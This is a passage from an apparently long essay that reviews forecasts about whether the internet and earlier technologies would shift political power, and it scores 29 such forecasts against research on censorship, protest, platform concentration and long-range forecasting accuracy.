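Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, published *Technologies of Freedom* in 1983, when few people outside universities had used a computer network. He expected networked computers to become the printing presses of the next century, and he described a "network of networks" that would carry films, music, money, news and petitions. American law left print almost free of regulation but licensed broadcasters, and Pool feared that print would come under the broadcasters' rules once it moved onto wires. He thought nothing in the technology required this, because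 it was cheap, easy to use and gave its users computing power. He wrote that "only political errors" could make computer networks less free than the printing press, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool’s “Technologies of Freedom” Turns 30* (2013).

Pool worried more about regulators than about companies. He thought most monopolies existed "by grace of the police and the courts" and would vanish if the law stopped protecting them. But he accepted that governments might have to make carriers connect with each other, and he wanted to stop anyone from using a bottleneck to extend control.

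Former US president Ronald Reagan predicted in London on 13 June 1989, nine days after Chinese troops cleared Tiananmen Square, that "the David of the microchip" would bring down "the Goliath of totalitarianism", because technology would make it harder for a state to control what its people learned. Los Angeles Times' *Tide of Democracy Sweeping Over China, East Europe, Reagan Says* also quotes him as saying that it might take "years or even decades", but that the people of China and Eastern Europe would one day live in democracies.

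John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, went further. In February 1996 a new American law made indecent language online a crime. Barlow responded with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), arguing that governments had no sovereignty online and no means of enforcement that users had reason to fear. He wrote that users had no bodies there for police to seize and could copy any idea endlessly at no cost. He accused seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, of putting up "guard posts" at the frontier of cyberspace, and predicted that these would work for only a short time. But he conceded that governments would go on ruling people's bodies.

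In March 2000, Bill Clinton wanted Congress to give China permanent normal trading status as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (Clinton 2000), he forecast that liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem" and compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. The number of internet addresses in China had grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and the trade deal would make equipment even cheaper by removing tariffs.

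Clinton also made a less quoted argument, that the Communist Party's power had come partly from being everyone's employer, landlord and shopkeeper, and that private business was taking over those roles. He said that WTO membership would not create a free society overnight and did not guarantee political reform. In *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he admitted that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. But he also said that in a knowledge economy innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

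### The dissenters

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig (1999), in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, denied that the internet had any nature at all. It had only code, meaning the hardware and software that people had written, and they could write it differently. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The early internet was hard to regulate because a government could not easily tell who a user was or where he was.
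2. Those were features of its design, and designs change.
3. Businesses want to know their customers, protect their property and keep out disruption, so they will add software that identifies and tracks people.
4. A government then has no need to chase every user. It can require a smaller number of companies to build what it wants into their code.

Lessig concluded that cyberspace, left to itself, would become "a perfect tool of control". By "perfect" he meant that software could enforce rules that had been too expensive to police. For example, a bookseller cannot stop customers from rereading a printed book or lending it to a friend, but software can enforce those limits on every digital copy for almost nothing.

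He already had an example of a privately governed space in America Online, then the biggest American internet service. Members could meet in its chat rooms, but each room held at most 23 people, and members had nowhere to address the whole membership. The company's head could write to all of them, and the company could record what they did.

In *What Larry Doesn't Get* (2000), a libertarian reply to Lessig, David Post accepted that code regulates behaviour and that governments would try to change it. He rejected Lessig's remedy, that the public should decide collectively what kind of code it wanted. Post thought liberty was safer if many designers offered different rules and users chose among them. His argument works only if users can switch from one set of rules to another reasonably easily.

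In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, Kalathil and Boas (2003) tested the optimists' claim on eight countries: China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. They criticized optimists for collecting stories of online protest and ignoring everything else that people and governments did with the internet. So for each country they looked at use by the public, the state, businesses and groups abroad.

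All of the eight states except Egypt controlled much of the physical network inside their borders. China let the market spread the internet quickly and then filtered and monitored it, while Cuba rationed access. The censors did not need to block everything, because many users avoided sensitive material and most entrepreneurs found it more profitable to cooperate. Online government services could make a regime more popular. Kalathil and Boas concluded that the internet was not necessarily a threat to authoritarian rule in the short and medium term. They thought a government was unlikely to shut off the whole network, because the economic cost would probably exceed the political gain.

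By 2009 social media had revived the optimism. When Iranians protested against a disputed presidential election that June, the journalist Andrew Sullivan declared that "the revolution will be Twittered". Evgeny Morozov replied in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that Iran and China were as stable and repressive as ever, and that such governments used the internet for surveillance, propaganda and distracting entertainment. Iran's police had used online material to identify and arrest protesters. He also rejected comparisons with Western radio broadcasts to the Soviet bloc, because joining a protest page reveals a person's list of friends, while listening to Radio Free Europe at home left no record.

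Morozov thought the internet had some use for supporters of democracy. Slee (2011), in *Internet-Centrism 1 (of 3)*, pointed out that Morozov wanted to rescue its promise from people who answered every question about democracy by talking about the internet. The Internet Governance Project's *What Is Evgeny Morozov Trying to Prove* (2011) praised his criticism of American foreign policy but complained that he had not applied his own framework consistently. That review appeared on 13 January 2011, the day before Tunisia's president fled the country after a month of protests that people had filmed and shared on Facebook. Egypt's president fell four weeks later.

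### Protest and trust in government

VK was Russia's dominant social network in December 2011, when crowds protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies VK's effect on the protests using a partly accidental reason why some cities had more users than others. Pavel Durov started VK among students at his university in St Petersburg, and they brought in friends from home, so cities that happened to send more students there in Durov's years got a head start. The paper adjusts for how many students each city sent several years earlier or later, so that a city's general ties to the university would not distort the result.

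A 10% increase in VK's penetration raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. The article reporting these estimates received an online corrigendum in 2023, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact figures.

Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK increased protests by making them easier to coordinate. It did not do so by turning people against the government, since support for the government was higher where VK had spread further. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, and the effect appeared only once enough people had joined. Both findings would be expected if VK was useful as a single place where everybody could see when and where to gather.

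China's censors seem to have cared more about preventing collective action than silencing criticism. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, 2013) tracked which posts disappeared from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services. Posts attacking leaders and policies were no more likely to disappear than others. Censors mostly removed posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government.

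Mobile internet has lowered people's approval of their governments in most of the world. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) combined maps of the spread of 3G mobile networks with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell as 3G arrived in a region. Because 3G might have reached discontented places first, the researchers also estimated its effect using the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and slows construction. The effect was absent where governments censored the internet, and larger where they censored only the older media.

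People with 3G do seem to have learned something true. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak, revealed the secret offshore companies of politicians in many countries, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G coverage. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as 3G spread. Populist parties gained votes, but other opposition parties did not. Voters gained power over the people in office, though many people who value such accountability would dislike the results.

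*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Yuyu Chen and David Yang, 2019) bears on whether China's rulers would be in trouble if the filters failed. Over 18 months, Chen and Yang followed nearly 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them free software that got round the national firewall. Nearly half of those given it never activated it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also paid some students for a few months to answer quizzes based on foreign news. Those students kept reading it after the payments stopped. They came to know more, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the economy.

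Information therefore mattered a good deal to people who read it, but few looked for it. The students also told their roommates little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang estimated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more citizens got uncensored access. But their subjects were elite students with much to gain from the existing system, and a recession or a scandal could increase the demand for foreign news.

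Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and three colleagues (2023) reviewed 496 articles in *A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy*. Digital media use was associated with more political participation and information consumption, often in autocracies and new democracies. It was also associated with lower trust, more populism and more polarization, most clearly in established democracies. Most of the articles report correlations, but the smaller set of causal studies found broadly similar results. These findings fit the view that the internet weakens whoever is in office, but they are less informative about who gains.

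### How autocrats adapted

The study of VK covered a wave of protest that was already under way, and internet access may have a different effect before protests begin. In *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019), Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød compared cities in more than 60 autocratic countries, using network traffic to estimate how many people were online in each city. Protests were less likely to begin in cities with more internet access, but once a protest had begun, it was more likely to continue and to spread to other cities where access was higher. Their explanation is that governments use the technology in quiet times to watch and persuade people, while activists benefit most when events move too fast for censors.

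Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. A dictator who cannot tell loyal citizens from hostile ones may try to win everybody over by spending money on schools and clinics. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argued that a dictator has less need to do this once he can identify his opponents. Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield, a police project that linked databases and monitored communications, and that reached some counties earlier than others. After it arrived, counties spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. Other changes in those counties may have contributed, but the pattern fits his theory. Ordinary people lost bargaining power because the state knew more about them, much as they did when it needed fewer of them as soldiers.

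A government can also switch the network off. Burma's generals did so in 2007, and Egypt's government cut off almost the whole country for five days in January 2011. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour later argued that the Egyptian shutdown helped spread the protests in Cairo, because people went outside to find out what was happening. Even so, Access Now, a digital rights organization, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. In January 2026, Iran cut off nearly all its people while its forces were killing protesters.

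Censorship in China has become more local. Mingshi Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Wall Behind a Wall* that Henan province was running its own firewall, which at one time or another blocked about 4.2 million domains, more than five times as many as the national firewall. This is decentralization of a sort, since a province now decides what to block, but it leaves Henan's residents worse off.

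Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, reported in *Freedom on the Net 2025* that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 28 of the 72 countries it assessed and improved in 17. China and Burma had the worst scores. The scores depend on experts' judgements, and a country's score can fall because people do more online that the police can punish.

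### Open protocols and concentrated platforms

Anyone can still set up a website or a mail server without asking permission, as they could in 1995. The internet's protocols specify how machines exchange messages, but not how people find things worth reading, decide whom to trust, or find their friends. Companies that solved those problems grew very large, though the network itself stayed open.

Email shows how power can concentrate even when nobody owns the system. Because anyone could send mail, advertisers sent huge amounts of it. Post describes an early defence, a list of internet providers that a group of volunteers accused of helping spammers. Other providers subscribed to the list and deleted all mail to or from the addresses on it. Post admired this as bottom-up rule-making, while Lessig called the volunteers vigilantes. The volunteers had created a bottleneck on an open protocol without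 any legal power. Most people now leave the filtering to a few large companies such as Google and Microsoft, and a small mail server that one of them distrusts has trouble reaching that company's users.

In *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), the American political scientist Matthew Hindman found a similar concentration in what people read. Links and visits went overwhelmingly to a few political sites, partly because search engines favoured pages that many others linked to. Publishing had become cheap, but readers' attention was as scarce as before. The most widely read political bloggers were also highly educated, and at least as likely as newspaper columnists to have attended elite universities.

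His later book, *The Internet Trap* (2018), explains why the leaders tend to stay ahead. Large sites can pay for faster servers, constant testing and better recommendations, which bring visitors back slightly more often. In one test Hindman mentions, Google delayed its results by about half a second and people searched much less. Small advantages like these compound. If two news sites each start with 10,000 readers a day, and one grows by 0.2% a day and the other by 0.1%, the first will have about 20,700 daily readers after a year and the second about 14,400. After five years, the first will have about 383,000 and the second about 62,000.

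Social networks have a further advantage, because people join the network that their friends already use. The finding about VK and Facebook shows that protesters gained from this concentration too. But a dominant company was easy for the state to find. In 2014 Durov left Russia after refusing, by his own account, to give the security service data on protest organizers in Ukraine, and businessmen close to the Kremlin took control of VK.

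In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled about 90% of American searches in 2020, and in 2021 it paid Apple and other companies $26.3 billion, largely to make its search engine the default. Users could change the default, but most did not. In 2025 the same judge barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser.

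A platform's owner may also influence its users' opinions. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to see posts either in chronological order or as X's algorithm chose them. After seven weeks, users who had switched to the algorithm held more conservative views on some issues. Users who had switched away from it changed little, apparently because they kept following activists they had found through the algorithm. The effects were modest, and nobody outside X could see how the company had set the algorithm.

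In *Digital Technology and the Promise of Decentralization*, the sociologist Schrape describes how people attached the same hope of decentralization first to the Web, then to social media, and then to 3D printing and connected devices. In each case, more people could make or publish things, but they could not necessarily reach an audience without a large company's help. In the early 1990s, the American writer Howard Rheingold had warned that a small number of commercial interests might control a fast, nearly universal network and use it to consolidate their power.

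### Why protests rarely transferred power

Social media help people with a grievance to assemble, which used to be the slow part of a revolt. They help much less with getting soldiers and police to stop obeying, which is usually how governments fall, or with running the country afterwards.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted more new nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence in the 2010s than in any earlier decade since 1900. About a third of those that ended in the 2010s succeeded, compared with about two-thirds in the 1990s. Chenoweth suggests several reasons, including that campaigns relied on street demonstrations at the expense of strikes and other pressure, and that governments learned from one another. The internet alone therefore can't explain the decline.

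The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's explanation in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) fits the evidence well. Before the internet, organizing a large march took months of meetings, fundraising and negotiation, and by the end the organizers had leaders, money and practice in settling disputes. A movement that uses the internet to fill a square in a week has none of these, and when the government offers talks or changes its tactics, the movement may have no accepted way to respond. The government may also learn that such a crowd is less of a threat than a march of the same size that took months to organize.

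In Egypt, the army abandoned President Mubarak in February 2011 and took charge. The Muslim Brotherhood, which had spent decades building an organization, won the elections that followed, but the army removed the Brotherhood's president in 2013. Tunisia kept its new democracy longer, partly because its strong trade unions could mediate between the parties, but in 2021 its president suspended parliament.

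The protests of 2025 also had mixed results. In September Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people already angry about corruption protested. Police shot many of them, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands then debated possible successors on the chat service Discord, and one of their favourites, a former chief justice, became interim prime minister. A month later in Madagascar, soldiers joined a similar youth movement, the president fled, and a colonel took his place.

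### Scoring the forecasts

About half of American adults were online by 2000, so the dates for judging these forecasts are about 2020 and 2100.

Pool's predictions had proved partly right by 2020. Americans could publish online without a licence, and courts had stopped Congress from treating the internet like broadcasting, as he had hoped. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecency that had angered Barlow. But Pool was wrong that most monopolies would vanish without legal protection. Google and Facebook became dominant mainly through scale, habit and their users' connections to one another. His claim that only political errors could make networks less free is too vague to test, because anyone could call a later restriction a political error.

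Reagan was also partly right. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within months of his speech. But personal computers were rare there and the internet had barely arrived, so television, economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to send troops explain far more of the collapse. Fear of falling behind in computing may have made Soviet leaders readier to reform. In China, which Reagan had named, the Communist Party was still in power more than thirty years later, and technology had made it easier for the party to control information.

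Barlow was wrong that governments could not enforce their laws online. By 2020 they were arresting people for what they wrote on the internet and ordering companies to remove it. He was right that copying costs almost nothing, but governments can still arrest users and reach companies through their offices and bank accounts. Some of what he expected has happened, since file-sharers and people who use software to get round firewalls are hard to stop completely. He still stood by his declaration in 2016 (Greenberg, 2016, *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*).

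By 2020, Clinton's forecast about China had proved wrong. The country had nearly a billion internet users and several of the world's largest technology companies, but in 2018 it had abolished the limit on its president's terms. Clinton was right that the state would stop being everyone's employer and landlord, and this gave people more control over their private lives but not a say in government. He hedged about timing, so the forecast could still come true by 2100, but he had said that innovation and political empowerment were inseparable, and China had innovated for twenty years without giving its people political power.

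Lessig was partly right. Companies track people much as he expected, and governments do regulate through them. But his word "perfect" was too strong, and some changes have gone the other way. In 2016 WhatsApp encrypted the messages of about a billion people so that the company itself could not read them. Lessig was warning about what would happen if people did nothing, and some places did act, as the European Union did with its 2018 privacy law. The United States mostly did not, so his warning can be tested there.

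Kalathil and Boas were right for the period they chose. Most of their eight regimes still ruled in 2020, and Egypt's had returned in a harsher form. They were wrong that governments would hardly ever shut off the internet, since two of the eight, Burma and Egypt, did so within a decade. Their claim that the internet was "not necessarily a threat" was also much easier to get right than Barlow's or Clinton's, because only a string of internet-driven revolutions would have contradicted it. Their reasons deserve more credit than their conclusion, because they looked at who owned the cables and what businesses had to gain, and these factors explain China's later success in controlling the network.

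The uprisings of 2011 made Morozov look wrong within weeks, because they showed that online organizing could help to remove a ruler when the army allowed it. By 2020 he looked mostly right, since Iran and China had kept their governments and improved their surveillance. Rheingold's warning about the companies was also right. By 2020 a handful of them controlled most of what people searched for, watched and shared.

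## How often contemporaries were right

Across the six technologies, 29 forecasts qualify for scoring. The table gives each forecast's mark and the date of each check. The first check usually falls about 20 years after the technology was widely adopted. The last column records whether the cause the forecaster named was at work, whether or not the forecast came true.

| Technology | Forecast | Relation of power | Outcome | Did the stated mechanism operate? |
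|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Filippo de Strata, 1470s: cheap Bibles will lead people away from their priests | clergy and laity | wrong in 1500, partly right by 1580 | partly |
| Printing | Innocent VIII, 1487: unsupervised presses will damage the faith | Church and critics | wrong in 1500, partly right by 1580 | yes |
| Firearms | Engels, 1878: conscripts will turn on their rulers | rulers and soldiers | wrong in 1898, partly right by 1978 | partly |
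| Firearms | Engels, 1895: street fighters will lose to modern armies | governments and urban rebels | right in 1910 and 1990 | yes |
| Firearms | Orwell, 1945: tanks and bombers favour despots | rulers and subjects | partly right in 1960 | partly |
| Radio | Amateurs, about 1910: the air will stay open | amateurs and licensing authorities | wrong in 1930 and 2010 | yes, but licensing outweighed it |
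| Radio | Marconi, 1912: wireless will make war impossible | state and state | wrong in 1930 and 2010 | none given |
| Radio | Marconi, 1912: one company will run the world's wireless | rival companies | wrong in 1930 and 2010 | none given |
| Radio | Marconi, 1912: railways and mills will pass to the public | owners and the state | partly right by the 1960s | no |
| Radio | Goebbels, 1933: radio will strengthen rulers who control it | rulers and subjects | partly right in 1950 | partly |
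| Nuclear | Orwell, 1945: a few super-states will dominate the rest | great and small states | right in 1965 | yes |
| Nuclear | Orwell, 1945: subjects will lose the power to revolt | rulers and subjects | wrong in 1965 and since | no |
| Nuclear | Seitz and Bethe, 1946: others can build a bomb in about five years | United States and rivals | right in 1949 | yes |
| Nuclear | *One World or None*, 1946: common government or nuclear war | states and a world authority | wrong in 1965 and since | no |
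| Nuclear | McNamara, 1963: eight more nuclear states in a decade | nuclear states and others | partly right in 1973 | partly |
| Nuclear | Hayes, 1977: more reactors will bring authoritarian rule | government and citizens | wrong in France by the 1990s | no |
| Computers | Leavitt and Whisler, 1958: decisions will move to the top | head office and middle managers | wrong in 1985 | partly |
| Computers | Burlingame, 1961: middle managers can gain | head office and middle managers | partly right in 1985 | partly |
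| Computers | Baran, 1966: linked systems will amount to a national databank | agencies and citizens | right in 1985 | yes |
| Computers | Westin, 1967: computerized records will erode privacy | record-keepers and citizens | partly right in 1985 | yes |
| Computers | Nelson, 1974: the public can take computing from specialists | specialists and users | partly right in 2005 | partly |
| Internet | Pool, 1983: networks can be as free as print | regulators and publishers | partly right in 2020 | partly |
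| Internet | Reagan, 1989: the microchip will defeat totalitarian states | rulers and subjects | partly right in 2020 | hardly |
| Internet | Rheingold, early 1990s: a few companies may control the network | companies and users | right in 2020 | none given |
| Internet | Barlow, 1996: governments cannot enforce their laws online | governments and users | wrong in 2020 | partly |
| Internet | Lessig, 1999: commercial code will make control easy | governments and users | partly right in 2020 | yes |
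| Internet | Clinton, 2000: the internet will spread liberty in China | party and citizens | wrong in 2020 | partly |
| Internet | Kalathil and Boas, 2003: authoritarian regimes can survive it | rulers and subjects | right in 2020 | yes |
| Internet | Morozov, 2011: such regimes will use it themselves | rulers and subjects | partly right in 2020 | yes |

At the first check, six forecasts were right, eleven were partly right and twelve were wrong. Bussi, Bernardino, Kennedy, Beaton and Gallagher also made forecasts, but no outcome could have shown theirs to be right or wrong.

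In seven of the twelve wrong forecasts, the mechanism the forecaster described did operate, at least in part. Amateurs could afford to transmit by radio, and the internet users Barlow wrote about could copy files for free, but governments could still use licences and police to control them.

### Which kinds of forecast did better

Forecasts about cost and access were right most often. Seitz and Bethe correctly estimated how long a determined country would need to build a bomb, and Orwell correctly reasoned that few countries could afford one. McNamara, who forecast the number of future nuclear states, was partly right. Even failed forecasts were right about cost. Clinton correctly expected internet equipment to become cheap in China, but he was wrong to infer who would hold power from who could get the equipment.

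Forecasts about one narrow relation also did well. Engels considered only rebels behind barricades facing soldiers with magazine rifles, not peasants or colonial wars. The sweeping forecasts, such as Hayes's about society or Barlow's about all governments, were wrong. Orwell applied the same reasoning to two relations in one essay, and was right about great and small states but wrong about rulers and subjects.

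Four forecasts considered how a government would respond: those of Engels in 1895, Lessig, Kalathil and Boas, and Morozov. Two were right and two were partly right. However, three of the four were about the internet and came after the optimists had made their forecasts, and Morozov's had only nine years to be proved wrong before 2020.

Twelve forecasts expected the weaker party to gain or keep power, and only one of them, by Seitz and Bethe, was right at the first check. Fifteen expected power to gather or stay with the stronger party, and five were right. This is only weak evidence that forecasts of decentralization deserve less trust, because if the six right answers had fallen at random among the 27 forecasts, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would appear about one time in seven. Some forecasts of decentralization were also early rather than simply false. Those by Filippo,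 Innocent and Engels (1878) were wrong after 20 years but partly right after 100.

### How little six cases prove

Suppose that three out of six forecasts had come true, a success rate of 50%. Forecasters with quite different abilities could produce that result by luck. In 1934 the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact way to find the plausible range of success rates. Their method treats each forecast as an independent trial with the same chance *p* of success. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value of *p* that would not make the result very surprising.

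For the lower end, the probability of getting at least three right out of six is

20*p*³(1 − *p*)³ + 15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

In the sum, 20, 15, 6 and 1 are the numbers of ways to choose which three, four, five or six forecasts succeed. The sum is 0.025 when *p* = 0.118, so if forecasters were right only 12% of the time, they would get three or more of six forecasts right one time in 40. The upper end is the success rate at which three or *fewer* successes would be equally rare, which by symmetry is 88%. Leaving out 2.5% at each end gives a 95% interval of 12% to 88%, which is consistent with almost any view people hold about forecasting.

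Six right out of 29 is a success rate of 21%, with an interval of 8% to 40% by the same method. Counting "partly right" as success raises the rate to 17 out of 29, or 59%, with an interval of 39% to 76%. The estimate therefore depends as much on how the scorer treats mixed outcomes as on sampling luck.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 29 forecasts are not independent. Orwell and Marconi each made three of them, and all eight internet forecasts depend on much the same events in much the same countries. Taking one forecast per technology is safer, but the result then depends on which one is chosen. Choosing the earliest gives at most one right out of six (an interval of 0.4% to 64%). Choosing the least successful gives none, and choosing the most successful gives four (22% to 96%), since nobody was right about printing or radio at the first check.

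### Famous technologies, famous quotations

People study these six technologies because they spread and mattered, so forecasts that they would transform politics are more likely to look right. Marconi's wireless electric power never arrived, and his remarks about it survive mainly because his radio succeeded. A fair sample would also include devices that people expected to change the world but hardly anyone bought.

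The quotations are a biased sample too. Writers repeat Kennedy's remark about 25 nuclear states as an example of a bad forecast, and Orwell's essay because the phrase "cold war" caught on. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for a grant-making foundation, complained that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly. Selecting successes and selecting failures bias the sample in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

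Hindsight is harder to correct for. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people judged that ending more likely than did people who read the same account without being told the ending. Readers of Filippo de Strata today know about Luther, so they can easily see a prediction of the Reformation in what was partly a copyist's complaint about losing work. Contemporaries can also get too little credit. Most retellings leave out Clinton's careful remark that nobody could know what China would be like in 20 years, because the joke about Jell-O makes a better story.

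Vague wording makes both problems worse, because later readers can decide what a forecast meant. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

### The habit of promising democracy

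People make vague promises of freedom about so many technologies that these promises are little help in judging any one of them. Winner remarked that somebody hails almost every new invention as the salvation of a free society, and his examples include the space programme. Even Karl Marx, a critic of capitalism, wrote in 1853 that railways would dissolve the hereditary division of labour on which Indian castes rested. Castes still exist in India, although it has had a large railway network since the nineteenth century.

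Electricity attracted more of these hopes than most inventions. Steam power favoured large factories, because one big engine was cheaper to run than many small ones and its shafts and belts could not reach far. Electric wires could carry power to a cottage, so at the end of the nineteenth century the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin hoped that electric motors would let small workshops compete with factories. David Lilienthal, whose group proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and sold their power. In the 1940s he wrote *TVA: Democracy on the March*. Winner notes that Lilienthal found the promise of democracy in the electricity and phosphate fertilizer then reaching rural Americans.

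In *The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution* (1970), the American communication scholars James Carey and John Quirk criticized a line of writers, ending with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who expected electricity to undo the damage of the machine age by spreading people out, reviving communities and returning power to them. They argued that each generation made the same promise about a newer technology and overlooked the organizations that owned the system.

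The history of electricity supply supports them about control. Eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of America's private electricity business by 1932. The TVA was a public alternative, but by the mid-1950s about half of its power went to the federal government, mostly to plants making material for nuclear weapons. The hopes about access came true. About one American farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s, and about nine in ten had it twenty years later. Farm families gained a great deal, including some independence from hired labour, but they had no say over the company or agency that supplied their power. Electricity fits the pattern in the table, where forecasts about who would get access were more accurate than forecasts about who would have control.

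### The stirrup dispute

All these marks assume that historians can eventually tell what a technology did, but they still disagree about the effects of some technologies after a thousand years.

The American historian Lynn White Jr. proposed in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that the stirrup had helped to create feudalism. His argument ran like this:

1. A rider without stirrups who strikes hard with a lance risks falling off. Stirrups brace him, so he can strike with the weight of his horse.
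2. Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in the early eighth century, saw the advantage and wanted an army of such riders.
3. Warhorses, armour and years of training were expensive, so Martel seized Church land and granted it to men who would serve on horseback.
4. Those men became a landed warrior class that dominated western Europe for centuries.

In White's account, the stirrup greatly increased the power of lords over peasants, although a stirrup costs very little. He claimed that antiquity had imagined the centaur and the early Middle Ages "made him the master of Europe".

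In 1963 two British historians attacked White's book at length in the journal *Past & Present*. Peter Sawyer criticised its claims about the stirrup, and Rodney Hilton its claim that the plough had brought about an agricultural revolution. Sawyer accused White of "technical determinism", and *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, a later account, agrees that White's best-known line about the mounted warrior is fundamentally untrue. Bernard Bachrach, a historian of medieval warfare, then argued against the second step of White's argument, saying that Martel's armies had made little use of stirrups. A course essay from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) judges Bachrach's argument particularly destructive and finds Hilton similarly effective on the facts about farming.

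White partly protected himself by writing in the same book that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. That caveat does not save his thesis if Martel's men were not using stirrups. The thesis has survived anyway. Hariri and Wingender still cited White in 2025 for the claim that the stirrup made the feudal knight possible, and *Determined disjunction* (2019) credits him with largely helping to create the study of medieval technology.

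Some of the marks for the six technologies could change if historians revise their views. A scorer in 1962 could reasonably have marked "the stirrup will strengthen lords over peasants" as right, and a scorer in 1970 could have marked it as unproven, because the scholarship on the eighth century had changed. Similarly, if historians came to reject Rubin's evidence that presses helped cities turn Protestant, Filippo and Innocent would lose much of the credit they earned by 1580.

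White himself became modest about the uses of history. In his 1973 presidential address to the American Historical Association, he asked how well a farsighted medieval observer could have foreseen the effects of new inventions. He concluded that "history can offer no solutions" to anyone assessing a modern technology, because historical events do not repeat, but that it can suggest questions analysts tend to overlook.

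### Studies of long-range forecasting

Among studies that score many forecasts at once, the most encouraging result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army's research laboratory, gathered 81 predictions about ground warfare in or around 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists independently scored the predictions in their own fields for accuracy from 0 to 1, with four to ten scientists judging each one. The average score was 0.76.

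Accuracy differed greatly between kinds of technology. Predictions about information technology (sensors, cyber warfare, and command and control) averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. An earlier study by Richard Albright found something similar in experts' 1967 forecasts for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright explained that computing had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This fits the good record of claims about cost in the six cases.

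High accuracy depended partly on what Kott and Perconti chose to count:

- They counted a prediction as true if the device existed anywhere in the world by 2020, whether or not anybody had used it in a war or gained an advantage from it.
- They dropped qualifications, so "X may be possible if research on Z succeeds" became "X will be available".
- They left out strategic questions, statements too vague to check, and every important technology that the forecasters had failed to predict.
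- They scored predictions of absence like any others. One author predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one, so the set was bound to contain a success.

Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 study Kott and Perconti discuss, used a stricter standard and found a much lower success rate. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date, which for a forecast 20 years ahead meant within six years. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

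None of the forecasts in these studies were about power. By Kott and Perconti's standard, Barlow and Clinton would have earned full marks for expecting a vast, cheap global network. People in the armed forces also have reasons to be hopeful about new weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* points to ordinary biases such as underestimating how long projects take, to the American military's "can-do" culture, and to programme managers who exaggerate to win funding.

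*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the study that comes closest to testing forecasts of power. In 1988 and 1997 the American psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes and successful secessions. By 2022 all the 25-year forecasts could be checked.

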